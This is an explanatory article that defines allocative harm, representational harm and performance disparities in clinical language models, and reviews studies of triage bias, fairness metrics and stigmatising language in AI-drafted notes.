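# Allocative harm, representational harm and performance disparities in clinical language models: what each means and how to tell them apart

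## What do the three terms mean, and where do they come from?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses those patterns to generate text. Hospitals, clinics and patients now use these models for many medical tasks. A model may sort arriving patients by urgency (triage), suggest diagnoses or tests, recommend treatment, turn a consultation into a written note, condense a long record, or answer a patient's question about a medicine. In any of these tasks, the output can vary with a patient's race, sex, age, language, disability or income in ways the patient's condition does not explain. Researchers sort such failures into three kinds.

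Allocative harm, which some papers call "allocational harm", is an unfair distribution of care, resources or opportunities between groups. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank referrals to its heart clinic. Two patients have the same symptoms and test results, but the model ranks the one with a Nigerian surname lower, and she waits two months longer.

Representational harm occurs when a model's output stereotypes, demeans, misdescribes or leaves out a group, whether or not anyone's care changes. For example, a Black man misses one appointment because his bus did not run, and a model drafts a note that calls him "non-compliant" and hints that he wants drugs. His treatment that day stays the same, but the description goes into his record.

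A performance disparity exists when a model's output is less accurate, complete or usable for one group than for another without good reason. For example, a parent might ask a hospital's chatbot, in Vietnamese, how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and get a reply that leaves out the maximum daily dose, which the chatbot gives to parents who ask in English.

### Allocation and representation

The two older terms, allocative harm and representational harm, date from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach contrasted them in *The Problem With Bias*. Crawford's list of publications places the paper at that year's SIGCIS Conference, a meeting on computing, information and society. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes their concept of allocative harm as withholding opportunities or resources from certain people or groups.

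The distinction reached a much larger audience in December 2017, when Crawford gave the opening lecture, "The Trouble with Bias", at NIPS, then the largest machine-learning conference in the world. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, she said allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", and gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms, she said, occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". One of her examples was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as "gorillas". On her account, this was a harm even though nobody lost a loan or a job through the label.

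According to notes on the lecture published on Packt Hub, a technology publisher's site, Crawford separated the two harms because they differ in how easily they can be measured. An allocation happens at an identifiable moment of decision, so researchers can count it. Representation affects attitudes and beliefs slowly, which makes it much harder to formalise or track. Representational harm can also cause allocative harm, which Crawford illustrated with Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of online advertising. Sweeney had found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may pass over the applicant. Crawford argued that the link between Black names and crime does damage even if no employer ever sees it.

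She also thought her own field had been looking at only half of the problem. In a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast, she said that she and her co-authors had gone through the computer-science papers on bias and found that they dealt with economic harms in decisions about jobs, bail and credit.

Three years later, the balance in language technology looked almost reversed. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process written language. They sorted each paper by the harm that motivated it and again by the harm its technique could measure or reduce. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four offered a technique for it. Stereotyping was a motive in 50 papers, and 58 offered a technique for it.

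The contrast probably arises because the two groups of researchers studied different kinds of systems. Software that scores defendants or loan applicants makes allocations, so its researchers focus on allocation. But 54 of the 146 language papers dealt with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system, which do not allocate anything themselves. About 16% of the papers named an immediate harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant allocative one, usually the unfair sorting of résumés, but many of them assumed the allocative harm without measuring it. Researchers who study medical models could make the same assumption, but a finding that a model associates a disease with one ethnic group does not by itself show that any patient received worse care.

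More broadly, Blodgett and colleagues complained that researchers rarely explained what they meant by bias. Researchers had used "racial bias" for word embeddings that placed African American names close to unpleasant words, for sentiment scores that shifted when the name in a sentence changed, and for filters that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets. This work covered both text about Black people and text written by them. Twenty-three of the surveyed papers gave a vague motive or none. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

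Medical studies also need to specify which kind of bias they mean, because a hospital would respond to each kind differently. "The model is biased against older patients" could mean that it recommends fewer operations for them, describes them all as frail and confused, or misreads the questions they type.

### The third category

Neither of the 2017 terms obviously covers a system that simply works badly for some people. Early writers put that failure under representation. Crawford's lecture divided representational harm into five forms, which *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists as stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, recognition and ex-nomination. (Ex-nomination means that a dominant group goes unnamed because everyone treats it as the norm.) According to the Packt Hub notes, her examples of "recognition" included Nikon camera software that took Asian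 faces to be blinking and HP software that had trouble detecting darker-skinned faces. These are technical errors in a narrow sense, but Crawford argued that a machine's failure to register a person's face also affects that person's dignity.

Blodgett and colleagues likewise counted differences in system performance as representational harms, and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists "disparate system performance" among them. This makes sense for a camera that cannot find a face, but less sense for the chatbot that omitted the maximum dose. The chatbot's reply contains no statement about Vietnamese people and may be polite, but the parent still gets a worse answer.

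Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, gave performance a category of its own. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wanted to improve benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score models. Their three definitions, slightly reworded, are these:

- **Representational harm:** a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair portrayal of someone on the basis of identity.
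- **Allocational harm:** an inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services.
- **Capability fairness:** performance that is equal across groups, or "justifiably different".

Rauh and colleagues added capability fairness for a practical reason. An allocation is an event in the world, such as a loan or a job offer, while a benchmark evaluates only the model's text. They classified 17 existing benchmarks and marked ten as tests of representational harm, seven as tests of capability and none as tests of allocation (one counted as both representational harm and capability, and another fitted none of the categories). Researchers can compare a model's accuracy between groups without tracking what happens to people afterwards, and Rauh and colleagues thought that gaps in performance might well lead to real harms later. That expectation is reasonable, but their paper does not test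 it, and they describe working out which scores reflect harm in actual use as an open challenge.

"Capability fairness" is the desirable state, and a performance disparity is its absence. The phrase "justifiably different" in the definition allows for differences that have a good reason. Medicine has more of these than most fields, because a patient's age or sex often affects the right answer.

Performance disparities are also called "quality-of-service" harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), who credit the term to Bird and colleagues, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and found strong agreement in the literature on three types of harm: representational, allocative and quality-of-service. They added two broader types, harm to relations between people and harm to social systems. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use the first three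 types in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, but Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Large Language Models*, organise their discussion of ethics and law around representational and allocative harm alone.

The definitions also differ in whom they cover, which matters in a clinic. Ziems and colleagues define quality-of-service harm as a difference in how useful a model is to its *users* from different social groups. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions *about* one group less accurately than questions about another. Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a model, and the model misses heart attacks more often when the patient is a woman. If only users count, the model may serve every doctor equally well and show no disparity, while more women go undiagnosed. Rauh and colleagues' wording covers this case, and clinical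 research needs a definition that does, because the user and the patient are often different people.

### The definitions in clinical research

*Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) applied the three categories to medicine. It is a systematic review, meaning that the researchers searched medical databases by rules fixed in advance and assessed every study that qualified. The search ran to 27 January 2025 and yielded 38 studies. For each study, they recorded where the bias came from, which groups it affected and which harm it produced.

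They classify a difference as allocative harm when a model "systematically allocates resources or opportunities unfairly across different groups", and as representational harm when a model reinforces negative stereotypes or diminishes the status of certain groups. They give no comparable test for performance disparities and use that category for every remaining kind of difference.

So performance disparity is the review's residual category, and a finding can get that label even if no group received worse output. Suppose a model writes longer discharge instructions for patients over 70. The extra length withholds nothing and insults nobody, so under the review's rule it is a performance disparity, even if the longer instructions are just as clear and correct, or better. Under the standard of Rauh and colleagues, one would first have to show that performance was unequal and that nothing justified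 the inequality. The review's abstract describes the category as "variable output quality", which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words but narrower than the rule in its methods section. Readers who see the label in the review need to check whether the original study found *worse* output for a group or only *different* output.

The review also departs from the 2022 definitions on allocation. Rauh and colleagues reserved "allocative harm" for outcomes in the world, so they found no benchmark that measured it. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues give differing treatment recommendations as their example of allocative harm, although a recommendation is still text and a doctor may ignore it. Many of the clinical studies therefore measure allocation in the review's broader sense, but only something that comes before it in the 2022 sense.

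### How researchers look for these harms

One basic test is the counterfactual vignette, a short patient case that a researcher gives to a model several times, changing only the patient's identity. The case might describe a 58-year-old with two hours of chest pain, along with blood pressure, medical history and current medicines. One version calls the patient a white man and another a Black man. The part that changes is the demographic cue, which can be a stated race, as here, or a name, a language or a way of writing. Because the medical facts stay fixed, any difference between the answers must come from the cue or from chance. Chance is possible because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

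Researchers can use the same vignette to study any of the three harms, depending on which part of the model's response they compare. Whether the model recommends hospital admission is relevant to allocative harm, the adjectives it applies to the patient are relevant to representational harm, and the correctness of its diagnosis is relevant to performance disparities.

Rauh and colleagues point out several ways in which swapping identity terms can mislead. Writers tend to state an identity when it departs from the majority and omit it otherwise, a pattern linguists call marking. For example, "the gay man" is a more common phrase than "the straight man". A vignette with no stated race is therefore a poor neutral baseline, because a model may assume the majority group, and a version that adds "white" may read oddly for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Results can also depend on the word chosen.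 In DeepMind's tests of its earlier model Gopher, the measured gender bias changed with the term researchers used, such as "female" or "girl".

Swapping a patient's identity in a vignette can also change the relevant medical facts. Changing "man" to "woman" in a case of lower abdominal pain makes pregnancy a possibility, so a competent doctor's answer should change too. Vignettes also test only the model's advice, not what happens to a patient afterward. Rauh and colleagues judged that all the benchmarks they examined were far from real use, and noted that many relied on short passages of text, whereas a hospital record may run to hundreds of pages.

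A vignette can also miss some harms because the researcher supplies the patient's identity. Suppose a medical school asks a model to invent a hundred practice cases of drug addiction without specifying identity, and nearly all of the patients come out poor and Black. Each case might be plausible, and a teacher who read only one would find nothing wrong. Rauh and colleagues call this a distributional harm, one that appears only across many outputs. Their example is a model that refers to doctors as men more often than as any other gender, although "he was a doctor" is harmless as a sentence. An instance harm is visible in a single output, such as a slur or the note that called a patient non-compliant over a missed bus. The heart clinic's ranking is distributional for anyone who sees only one referral at a time, because a single patient's low rank looks like an ordinary judgement and the unfairness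 appears only when someone compares many similar patients.

The distinction affects what a researcher should measure. The natural aim with instance harms is to reduce their number, whereas distributional harms are usually measured by comparing groups, for example by the average score each receives. A comparison between groups can miss instance harms. A model that wrote insulting remarks into the notes of every group at the same rate would show no gap between groups, but it would still be unsuitable for a hospital. Rauh and colleagues make a similar criticism of StereoSet, a benchmark that compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. They note that some stereotypes are harmful enough that a model should never produce them, however the probabilities compare.

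It also helps to ask whom the output harms. The patient described in a note may never see it. Ziems and colleagues use the example of a model that helps physicians take notes to show that a system affects people who never use it, including patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators. The output can also harm its reader, such as the parent who relies on the chatbot's dose or a patient who finds an insult in her own record. Wider groups can be harmed too. If trainee doctors learn from those hundred practice cases, the harm falls on poor Black patients whom the model never described.

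Rauh and colleagues also include the person on whose behalf a model writes among those it can harm. A faulty translation can make someone appear to say something they didn't. In 2017, Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A patient who speaks to a nurse through a translation program faces a milder version of this risk when the program mistranslates a symptom.

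Most tests have focused on the people a text describes. They were among the people at risk in all but three of the benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues classified. Readers are harder to study because whoever runs the test usually does not know who they will be, and a test that changes the pronouns in a text cannot detect harm to them. For example, changing "he" to "she" in patient records does not show whether a parent who writes in Vietnamese gets the full dosing instructions. To test that, a researcher has to change the language of the question.

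## When does different treatment advice amount to allocative harm?

A counterfactual vignette can show that a model's advice depends on who the patient is. The difference amounts to allocative harm only if three conditions hold:

1. The advice concerns something of value, such as a bed, a scan, a drug, a referral or a place in the queue.
2. Groups with equal need receive it at different rates.
3. The model's output affects who gets it.

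Suppose a hospital uses a model to fill the urgent slots on its MRI scanner. Among patients with the same sudden weakness in one leg, the model recommends a scan for 80% of those with private insurance and 60% of those without, and the booking office follows its recommendations. All three conditions for allocative harm hold. If many of the patients without private insurance had already had a scan elsewhere that week, their need would be lower and the gap might be fair. If doctors booked every scan without looking at the recommendations, nobody would lose a scan because of the model.

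A model can harm a group by recommending too much care as well as too little. A psychiatric assessment can save a suicidal patient's life, but a homeless man with a broken wrist gains nothing from one. He waits longer for his cast, and the next doctor who opens his record may take his pain less seriously. An unneeded CT scan exposes a patient to radiation. Unneeded care also takes up time and equipment that other patients could use.

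### Advice that changes with income and identity

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a vignette test in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where most of the work took place, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case came in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds but identical clinical details, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

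The models' advice on triage, tests, treatment and mental health sometimes changed with the patient's background. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. Some models also recommended extra care, especially mental health assessments, because of a patient's demographics rather than medical need.

An earlier and smaller version of the study gives a sense of the sizes involved, although its figures are not those of the published one. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 cases in 24 versions. One version named no identity and served as the control, and the other 23 each named one. Nine models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered four multiple-choice questions about every version:

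- Is the patient urgent?
- Does the patient need no tests, basic tests, simple imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging?
- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, or enter a ward or intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

That makes 432,000 answers. Some of the statistically significant differences were these:

| Question | Patient group | Model | Change from control |
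|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Black; Native American | Llama 3.1 70B | +2.7% |
| Urgency | Homeless | Gemma 2 9B | +3.0% |
| Testing | High-income | Qwen 2 72B | +7.4% |
| Level of treatment | Homeless | Phi 3.5 mini | +13.6% |
| Level of treatment | Middle-income | Phi 3.5 mini | −4.3% |
| Mental health assessment | Homeless | GPT-4o | +73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | Transgender men | GPT-4o | +40.6% |
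| Mental health assessment | Bisexual | Qwen 2 72B | +36.4% |
| Mental health assessment | Arab | Phi 3.5 mini | −8.2% |

All nine models showed significant differences on mental health, seven on treatment, four on testing and two on urgency. When the models were pooled, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients had urgency scores 0.015 to 0.018 higher than the control, which is fewer than two extra "urgent" answers per hundred patients.

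The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. For GPT-4o, Omar and colleagues report the 73.3% rise as a difference of 0.840 in average score, and the 40.6% rise as a difference of 0.584. Both rises are measured against the same control group, but these figures imply two different averages for it. Each model also answered each version only once, so the small differences in urgency are more likely to be due to chance than the large ones in mental health.

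The imaging result comes close to the everyday idea of unfair allocation, because scans are valuable and the rich and poor versions of a patient have the same symptoms. But the 2024 version of the study compared each group with an unlabelled patient, not with a correct answer, so it cannot show whether the models recommended too few scans for poor patients, too many for rich ones, or both. Too few scans could mean missed diagnoses among the poor, while too many would expose the rich to needless radiation and lengthen the wait for everyone else.

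### Places in the queue

In triage, moving one patient up the list moves others down. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (can wait and needs little care).

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested race and sex together on this scale. They took the records of 205 real emergency patients, removed those with mostly missing data, and wrote 12 versions of each remaining record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They ran the resulting 2,280 scenarios through seven models, most of them from 2024.

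GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black women an average of 2.52, compared with 3.10 for both White men and Asian men. In Llama 3.1 70B, the differences by race were statistically significant but tiny, and the most and least urgent groups differed by only 0.06 of a level. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of race, sex or the two combined.

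Lee and colleagues write that White men came last in every model, but their table shows this for only three of the seven, including one tie. They also note that the preferences they found are the opposite of the usual disparities in health care. But it is still unfair to place a White man below an equally ill patient in the queue, for the same reason it would be unfair to do this to a Black woman.

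When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step before answering, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. A hospital that tested the model with one prompt and used it with another could badly misjudge its effect on the queue.

Some studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when the patient's identity changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a triage audit by Young and Matthews, found flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% across five commercial models when the patient's gender changed, as cited in their later paper, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). A flip rate does not show which group gained. If a model moved a hundred women up in priority and a hundred down by the same amount, its flip rate could be high even though women's average priority stayed the same.

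Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, avoided this problem by counting undertriage and overtriage separately. They used 352 records of children's emergency visits and ten models that anyone can download and run. Each model first rated how urgent a child's case was from the clinical details alone, then rated it again with one added line, for example that the family was homeless. The researchers told the models in the prompt to ignore such information. A less urgent second rating counted as undertriage, and a more urgent one counted as overtriage.

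Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 18.8% of cases when the added line described stable housing, and in 18.2% when it described homelessness. These similar rates don't show the direction of the changes. Nearly all the changes for stable housing were toward *less* urgent, while most of those for homelessness (15.6% of all cases) were toward *more* urgent. A homeless child would thus tend to be placed ahead of a stably housed child with the same illness in the queue.

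Undertriage is usually the more dangerous error for the patient concerned. Overtriage may look generous, but in a crowded department it delays someone else.

Aljohani and colleagues also trained a copy of the model further on triage examples. Across all the added lines, the copy's ratings changed in 5.3% of cases, down from 16.0% for the original model. The copy still responded to new information, raising the urgency every time the added line said that the child was having a seizure. Larger size alone did not make ratings more stable, since the much larger GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating in 40.8% of cases.

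### When a referral may be a refusal

The value of some advice depends on the health system where it is given. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested versions of the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They wrote 32 versions of each of 19 teaching cases, covering every combination of the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. Each model answered each version of a case 25 times, giving 45,600 answers.

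The models advised sending uninsured patients to another health facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients. The gap was 1.1 points for ethnic minorities compared with Han Chinese patients, and 0.8 points for low-income compared with high-income patients. The insurance difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though Qwen accounted for most of that difference. There was no consistent pattern by ethnicity across cases.

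Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals of care, although in many countries a referral benefits the patient by getting them to a specialist. China does not require patients to go through a family doctor, and a hospital that sends an uninsured patient elsewhere avoids the risk of not being paid. Liu and colleagues contrast these referrals with GPT-4's, which tended to send patients to specialist or higher-level hospitals.

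Their interpretation is plausible, but it rests on how Chinese hospitals work rather than on what happened to any patient. It would be stronger if the models also sent uninsured patients to lower-level hospitals, or advised transferring them before giving urgent treatment. A referral rate alone doesn't show whether a model refers patients because they need a heart surgeon or because they cannot pay.

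Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in recommendations for CT, MRI or ultrasound, including between income groups. Omar's study did find an income gap, but the two teams used different models, languages and cases. The Chinese models also gave slightly higher agreement ratings to statements in favour of pain treatment when the patient was a man (4.25 against 4.12 out of 5 in one case), whereas Young and Matthews detected no disadvantage for women or minorities in pain care across 17 models.

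### Judging need by what happened next

Patients' outcomes can show which of them needed priority. Jarrett, Yun and colleagues used outcomes this way to study emergency triage in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (2026), which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Young and Matthews's summary, a psychiatric history, frequent emergency visits, homelessness, substance use and age each led models to reorder patients in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance status did not.

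Data on patients' outcomes can show whether a change in how a model ranks them is also a mistake. Suppose two patients arrive with chest pain, and one later needs intensive care while the other goes home that evening. If a mention of homelessness makes the model rank the sicker patient below the other, it has made a mistake as well as treated people differently. A vignette test without outcome data would show only that the order had changed.

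Outcomes are an imperfect guide to need because treatment affects them. A patient may do well because a nurse saw her within five minutes, and she will then look in the record as if she could have waited. Young and Matthews also give no effect sizes for the audit, so it is stronger evidence of which details matter than of how much they matter.

The finding on homelessness does not necessarily contradict the studies in which models rated homeless patients as *more* urgent, since the models may have differed and a model can also do harm by overrating the urgency of patients who could have waited. A hospital that checked a model only by swapping the patient's race might approve it without learning that it misjudges people with a psychiatric history. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) likewise reports discrimination in triage after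 looking beyond race, at 32 indirect signals of a patient's background.

### Two gaps, and what an average can hide

Researchers commonly measure unequal allocation in two ways. The selection-rate gap, also called the demographic parity gap, compares the share of each group that receives something:

$$\text{selection-rate gap} = \frac{\text{people in A who receive it}}{\text{all people in A}} - \frac{\text{people in B who receive it}}{\text{all people in B}}$$

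The equal-opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only among people who need or qualify for the thing:

$$\text{equal-opportunity gap} = \frac{\text{people in A who need it and receive it}}{\text{all people in A who need it}} - \frac{\text{people in B who need it and receive it}}{\text{all people in B who need it}}$$

The two versions of a counterfactual vignette have identical clinical details, so the patients normally have equal need, and a gap in selection rates is informative without adjusting for need. Good care may produce such a gap in a real hospital, where one group may be sicker than the other.

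Both formulas are based on who *received* something, but many tests of language models only compare the average scores the model assigns to each group. Suppose a model scores 100 patients for intensive care, and a higher score means higher priority. In group A, 45 patients have a score of 0.50 and five have a score of 0.90. In group B, all 50 patients have a score of 0.54. Group A's average is (45 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.90) ÷ 50, also 0.54. A test that compared averages would find no difference between the groups, but if the hospital has five beds and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, all five go to group A.

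Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common measures of bias in models' scores predict gaps in who gets picked. Ten models scored candidates in two tasks, screening résumés for jobs and grading English essays, and a simulated decision-maker picked the top few. The researchers reported how well the bias measures matched the gaps as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

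For résumés, the difference in average scores was almost useless for predicting gaps in selection. Its correlations with the selection-rate gap (0.13) and the equal-opportunity gap (−0.02) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. For essays, the correlations were much higher, at 0.89 and 0.70. Cyberey and colleagues think the shape of the score distributions explains the contrast. The essay scores were fairly balanced around the middle, while the résumé scores were lopsided, with more extreme values. Because the average reflects every candidate's score, it can be a poor guide to hiring, which depends only on who scores highest.

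These errors could also lead a buyer to choose a less fair model. When Cyberey and colleagues used the usual measures to rank the ten models by fairness on the résumé task, models with larger selection gaps often ranked above models with smaller ones.

They recommend using the rank-biserial correlation instead. It compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other, and equals the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher minus the share in which that candidate scores lower. Its correlations with the actual gaps ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across both tasks.

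Even this measure gives the wrong answer when there are five beds. There are 2,500 possible pairs of one patient from A and one from B. The patient from A has the higher score in 250 of them and the lower score in 2,250, so the measure is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, which suggests a strong advantage for group B. That would be right with 55 beds, because all 50 patients in B would get a bed and only five in A would. But with five beds, patients in A get all of them. A hospital should therefore simulate its own decision with its real number of beds, and not rely on any single summary of the scores.

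No one has shown that the correlations found in hiring and essay grading hold in medicine. But intensive care is like the hiring task in that a few people at the top of the list get everything, which is a reason to distrust average scores there too.

The five beds also show why allocation alone does not settle whether there was harm. The selection-rate gap is 5/50 − 0/50, or 0.10, whoever was actually ill. The equal-opportunity gap depends on who needed a bed:

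| Who needs a bed | Selection-rate gap | Equal-opportunity gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five patients in A with a score of 0.90 | 0.10 | Undefined, since nobody in B needs one | The beds went to the right people |
| Those five, and five patients in B who are just as ill | 0.10 | 1.00 | Everyone in need in A got a bed and nobody in B did |
| Five patients in A with a score of 0.50, and five in B | 0.10 | 0 | Nobody who needed a bed got one |

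Only the middle row shows a clear allocative harm to group B. Ten people each needed a bed and there were five beds, so five had to go without, but nothing about their illness explains why all five were in group B.

The last row shows a limit of the equal-opportunity gap. The model missed the same share of patients who needed intensive care in both groups, so the gap is zero, even though five people in group A were admitted without needing it. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also compares the patients who did *not* need intensive care. It would detect the difference here, because 5 of the 45 such patients in group A got a bed and none of the 45 in group B did. A study of unneeded psychiatric referrals has to make this comparison, because the people harmed are those who didn't need a referral, and the equal-opportunity gap leaves them out.

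All of this assumes a measure of need that doesn't reproduce past unfairness. Aljohani and colleagues cite a well-known failure that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed in 2019. A widely used program for managing patients' care used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as lower risk. Calculating an equal-opportunity gap with spending as the measure of need would have repeated this mistake.

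### From advice to care

The main objection to calling any of these results allocative harm is that vignette studies measure advice rather than the care patients receive. No patient in Omar's 1,000 cases missed a scan because of a model's advice. The models rated one written case at a time, with no queue and no limit on beds. Jarrett's audit used real outcomes to judge the models' priorities, but it did not show that a hospital acted on those priorities. A vignette study cannot demonstrate allocative harm under the narrow definition that Rauh and colleagues used for benchmarks, which counts only events in the world.

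This objection is correct, and it rules out statements such as "language models deny scans to the poor". The finding that identity changed the advice still holds, provided the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Where a hospital lets software place patients in the queue without review, the advice itself allocates care.

When a doctor reviews a model's advice, a gap between groups in that advice could lead to a smaller or larger gap in care. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 60 of 100 rich patients and 50 of 100 poor patients with the same symptoms. If doctors carry out a random half of the recommendations in each group and order no other scans, 30 rich and 25 poor patients get one, and the gap falls from ten to five. Suppose instead that doctors carry out every recommendation and also order scans for patients who complain about not getting one. If 20 of the remaining rich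 patients and five of the remaining poor patients complain, the totals become 80 and 55, and the gap widens to 25.

Evidence from other fields gives little reason to assume that review will fix the problem. Cyberey and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a model's predictions in unfamiliar subjects, and experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which risk scores changed people's decisions and worsened racial disparities. Neither result comes from doctors using language models, and doctors may be more willing to trust their own judgement.

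There is little direct evidence from patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that low-income patients, ethnic minorities and displaced people seem to have worse outcomes with telephone and digital triage, but that figures are still sparse. Poor internet access or illness that began earlier could also cause these outcomes. To find out what a model contributes, a hospital would need to record the model's advice, what the doctor then ordered and what the patient received, along with a measure of need that does not come from the model. It would also need comparable patients whose doctors worked without the model, because some of the gap may predate the model.

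## What counts as representational harm in clinical text?

A model can recommend the right care for a patient and still describe her unfairly. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines three forms of representational harm: stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. A taxonomy for medicine needs a fourth, false generalisation, because much medical knowledge consists of general statements about groups.

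Stereotyping treats members of a group as alike and treats some trait as a mark of membership. In clinical text, stereotypes are often implied rather than stated. For example, a model might describe the patient as homeless every time a teacher asks for a case of alcoholic liver disease. Corvi and colleagues also count flattering stereotypes. If a model's notes keep describing Asian patients as stoic, a nurse may miss severe pain.

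Demeaning language portrays people as inferior because of the group they belong to. An example is a note that calls a man with sickle cell disease a "frequent flyer" because his pain crises keep bringing him to the emergency department.

Erasure means playing down a group or its needs, or treating different groups as if they were the same. A model that summarises a transgender man's record might leave out that his cervical screening is overdue because the record lists him as male.

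A false generalisation is an untrue statement about a group, such as "people over 80 do not benefit from physiotherapy after a hip fracture". The best-known examples are false claims about how bodies differ by race. A false generalisation need not insult anyone, and a doctor can check it against research. Text can contain a stereotyped association, however, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Doubt, blame and insult

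Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, divide the stigmatising language in medical notes into three types, and pair each example with a neutral version:

| Type | Stigmatising | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
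| Maligning | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | after his own research, "he believes he may have fibromyalgia" |

One study added up to 21 stigmatising phrases to invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, and left the test results and vital signs unchanged. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose a treatment. All nine tended to choose less intensive care when given the stigmatising versions. One sentence was enough to shift the choices, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment.

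The models in that experiment read stigmatising language that people had written, whereas *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined text written by AI. The study covered two commercial products that turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, which a clinician then edits. It used notes from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, between late 2023 and mid-2025. Across 66,297 note sections, 21.4% of the AI drafts contained at least one term from a list of 251 stigmatising expressions, rising to 24.0% after clinicians edited them. The terms clinicians added included "apparently", "refused" and "poor historian", which means a patient who gives an unreliable account.

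The 21.4% figure probably overstates stigma. The word "control" accounts for 6,935 of the 19,877 matches in the drafts, and many of these may be phrases like "blood pressure under good control". Other matches include "failure", which doctors need to describe heart failure, and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. But a word list also misses any insult that uses ordinary words. Zhou and colleagues did not break the results down by race, sex or any other patient group, so their figures cannot show whether the drafts treat some groups worse than others.

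Some demeaning language can be identified without such a comparison, because the group it demeans is the people who have the illness. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions for substance use disorders* (2026), a review of AI tools for people with addictions, reports that models often use labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", especially when the user has used the word first. They use respectful wording more often for depression and anxiety.

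### What a summary leaves out

Every summary omits something, so an omission alone does not prove erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that anyone who alleges erasure has to describe a better text for comparison. Their definition has six parts, which the transgender man's summary can illustrate:

- **Target:** his need for cervical screening.
- **Object of analysis:** the summary.
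- **Base knowledge:** the full record, which the summary should reflect.
- **Background conditions:** an existing pattern that ought not to continue, such as transgender men missing screening because clinics file them as male.
- **Alternative:** a summary that mentions the overdue test, and so does less to continue that pattern.
- **De-emphasis:** the actual summary gives the test less weight than the alternative does.

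If the record had never mentioned screening, it would be unreasonable to blame the summary for leaving it out.

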